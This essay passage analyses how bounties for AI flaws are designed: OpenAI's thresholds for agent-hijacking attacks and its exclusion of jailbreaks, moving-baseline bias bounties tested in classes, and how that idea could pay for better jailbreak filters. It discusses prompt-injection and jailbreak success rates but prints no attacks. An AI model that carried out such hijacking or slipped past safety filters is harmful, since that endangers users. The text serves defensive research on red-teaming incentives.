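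One complaint in the post is about a rule that an attack on a user's agent must work at least half the time. It is a good point, because an attack that works 10% of the time would still hijack 100 agents if it reached 1,000 people. OpenAI's fuller terms, which the post quotes, also allow less reliable attacks with a serious effect if the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke.

A lower threshold would be easy to enforce, but the post's suggestion that a single success might be enough to qualify goes too far, because almost any odd result could then earn a reward. OpenAI could automatically run each reported attack 50 times and require at least three successes. An attack with a true success rate of 10% would pass this test 89% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% would pass 1.4% of the time. The reward could then rise with the success rate.

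OpenAI excludes jailbreaks mainly because it can't fix them the way it fixes software. The post quotes OpenAI's view that they are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". For reports outside its listed categories, OpenAI looks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps". These rules make sense if a report is worth only as much as the repair it leads to. But a report can also be valuable because it changes a decision. According to the post, a serious enough one could lead a company to suspend a model. OpenAI's private biology bounty makes more sense as a payment for that kind of information.

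OpenAI has been more generous with software flaws. In November 2026 it more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its rewards for medium, high and critical flaws, and a report can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). It also raised rewards from the previous 30 days to the new levels. This reassures researchers that they won't lose money by reporting a flaw just before a rise, though it can't produce new reports of the flaws already submitted.

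### Paying for an improvement on the last model

In all these programmes, the company decides what counts as a failure and then tries to repair it. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, designed a bounty in which entrants submit the repair too, and each accepted repair becomes the baseline that the next entrant has to beat. The bounty is for models that make predictions about people, such as whether someone has a job. Bias here means that the model makes more mistakes about some group than necessary.

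An entrant submits a rule that picks out a group and a better model for that group. Suppose the current model is wrong for 20% of people overall and 30% of people over 62, who make up a tenth of the population. The entrant submits the group "over 62" and a model that is wrong for 25% of them. The organiser tests this on held-out data, which entrants have never seen. If the test confirms the improvement, the organiser uses the entrant's model for everyone over 62 and the old model for everyone else. The overall error rate falls by a tenth of five points, or half a point, to 19.5%.

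Requiring entrants to submit a better model protects the organiser from reports it can't act on. For example, a photo-recognition model will always do badly on blurry images, and merely pointing this out would report a problem that nobody can solve. Testing on held-out data exposes entrants who have cherry-picked a few examples. If a later repair makes the model worse for a group from an earlier submission, the program goes back to the best earlier version for that group.

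The organiser pays in proportion to the fall in the overall error rate. As in Hanson's market, the payments add up to the price times the total improvement, however many people contribute. The error rate can't fall below zero, so at $1,000 per percentage point, a model that starts with 20% errors can't cost the organiser more than $20,000. If each repair must improve the model by at least half a point, she will accept no more than 40 repairs.

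The starting model has the same role as the opening price, and a weak one wastes money in the same way. Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified version of the framework in an undergraduate class, where 83 students in 36 teams worked with US census data. No money was involved. The table shows what one of the most successful teams would have earned at $1,000 per percentage point.

| Submission | Share of people | Overall error before | Overall error after | Payment |
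|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model for men | 52.4% | 27.96% | 22.03% | $5,930 |
| A model for women | 47.6% | 22.03% | 16.98% | $5,050 |
| 13 later submissions | Mostly small groups | 16.98% | 16.68% | $300 |

The first two submissions account for 97% of the money. They cover everybody, so they replaced the starting model with two better-trained ones. An organiser could have got that improvement by training a decent model before the contest opened. With the same $11,280 budget, she could then have paid $37,600 per percentage point for the later discoveries, which included problems with predictions for estate agents and retail supervisors.

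The payment rule also gives entrants little reason to reduce errors for small groups. One of the team's later submissions cut the error rate for people over 30 who worked unpaid in a family business from 22.6% to 14.5%, but this improvement would have earned only $17 because the group is 0.2% of the population. A sponsor who wants information about small groups would have to pay more for each person in them, which would weaken the simple limit on her total cost.

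Another difficulty is that the organiser has to reuse the held-out data for every submission, so entrants can gradually learn from her decisions which answers score well on it. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that she can safely handle a great many submissions if she has enough data. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million takes only about 65% more data. But to check gains of one percentage point among 1,000 submissions with 95% confidence, their formula requires almost 700 million held-out examples, and the largest dataset in the paper has about 197,000. The class exercise left this protection out.

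### What came after

*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a fuller test, in which 139 students in 45 teams worked on one shared model to predict people's incomes in the southern United States. This time the organisers started with a fairly accurate model. Over about a month the students made 6,914 submissions, but only 20, from 11 teams, changed the shared model. The final shared model beat the best single team's model by about 0.01%. This small margin suggests that the good starting model had left few easy gains to find.

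Even without prize money, the organisers had some of the problems of a software bounty. One team automated its search and sent 3,137 of the submissions, accidentally blocking the queue for everyone else. Another team made the first seven improvements, after which progress was harder. Globus-Harris and colleagues recommend limiting daily submissions and testing the minimum improvement required before the contest starts. If the minimum is too low, the model adapts to quirks in the held-out data, and if it is too high, the organiser rejects useful repairs. They also suggest paying more for the same improvement later in the contest, which would keep people working but, like Ozment's rising rewards, would also encourage them to hold back improvements.

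The 2024 team released its software so that others can run these contests on GitHub, but in practice bias bounties have mostly been small competitions with ordinary prizes. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, found five programmes launched between 2021 and 2024, all run by US organisations, with prize pools of $7,000 to $24,000. They list the 2022 framework as research and describe adoption of bias bounties as limited.

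Twitter ran the first of these programmes in 2021. It gave entrants the code of its image-cropping program and its own paper on the program's biases, and asked for "a substantial novel contribution" beyond that paper. Four judges scored the entries. A written baseline like this is a good way to avoid paying for what is already public, and it works for harms that nobody can measure with an error rate. But the scoring gave more points for harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, a nonprofit that studies harm from AI, objected that this discouraged entrants from looking at small groups, such as trans people. It also pointed out that the people who had first complained about the cropping got nothing.

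A moving baseline could also work for some AI safeguards. Anthropic tested its filters on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts, and the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Suppose Anthropic had started with the unprotected model and paid outsiders $1,000 for each percentage point they cut from that rate. The first person to submit filters as good as Anthropic's own would have earned $81,600, leaving only $4,400 for further improvements. The company should therefore build the best safeguard it can before it starts paying. AI can do some of this work. Anthropic reports that Claude, working autonomously, improved models' results on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure.

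The organiser would also have to measure refusals of harmless questions, because otherwise an entrant could collect the whole $86,000 with a filter that blocked everything. The held-out attacks must resemble the ones people will try next, which is harder to ensure. Globus-Harris and colleagues say their method corrects only errors that show up in the organiser's own data, and a collection of old jailbreaks won't contain a new kind. A company could use a moving baseline to improve its defences against known attacks, but it would still need a separate prize for the first person to find a new one.
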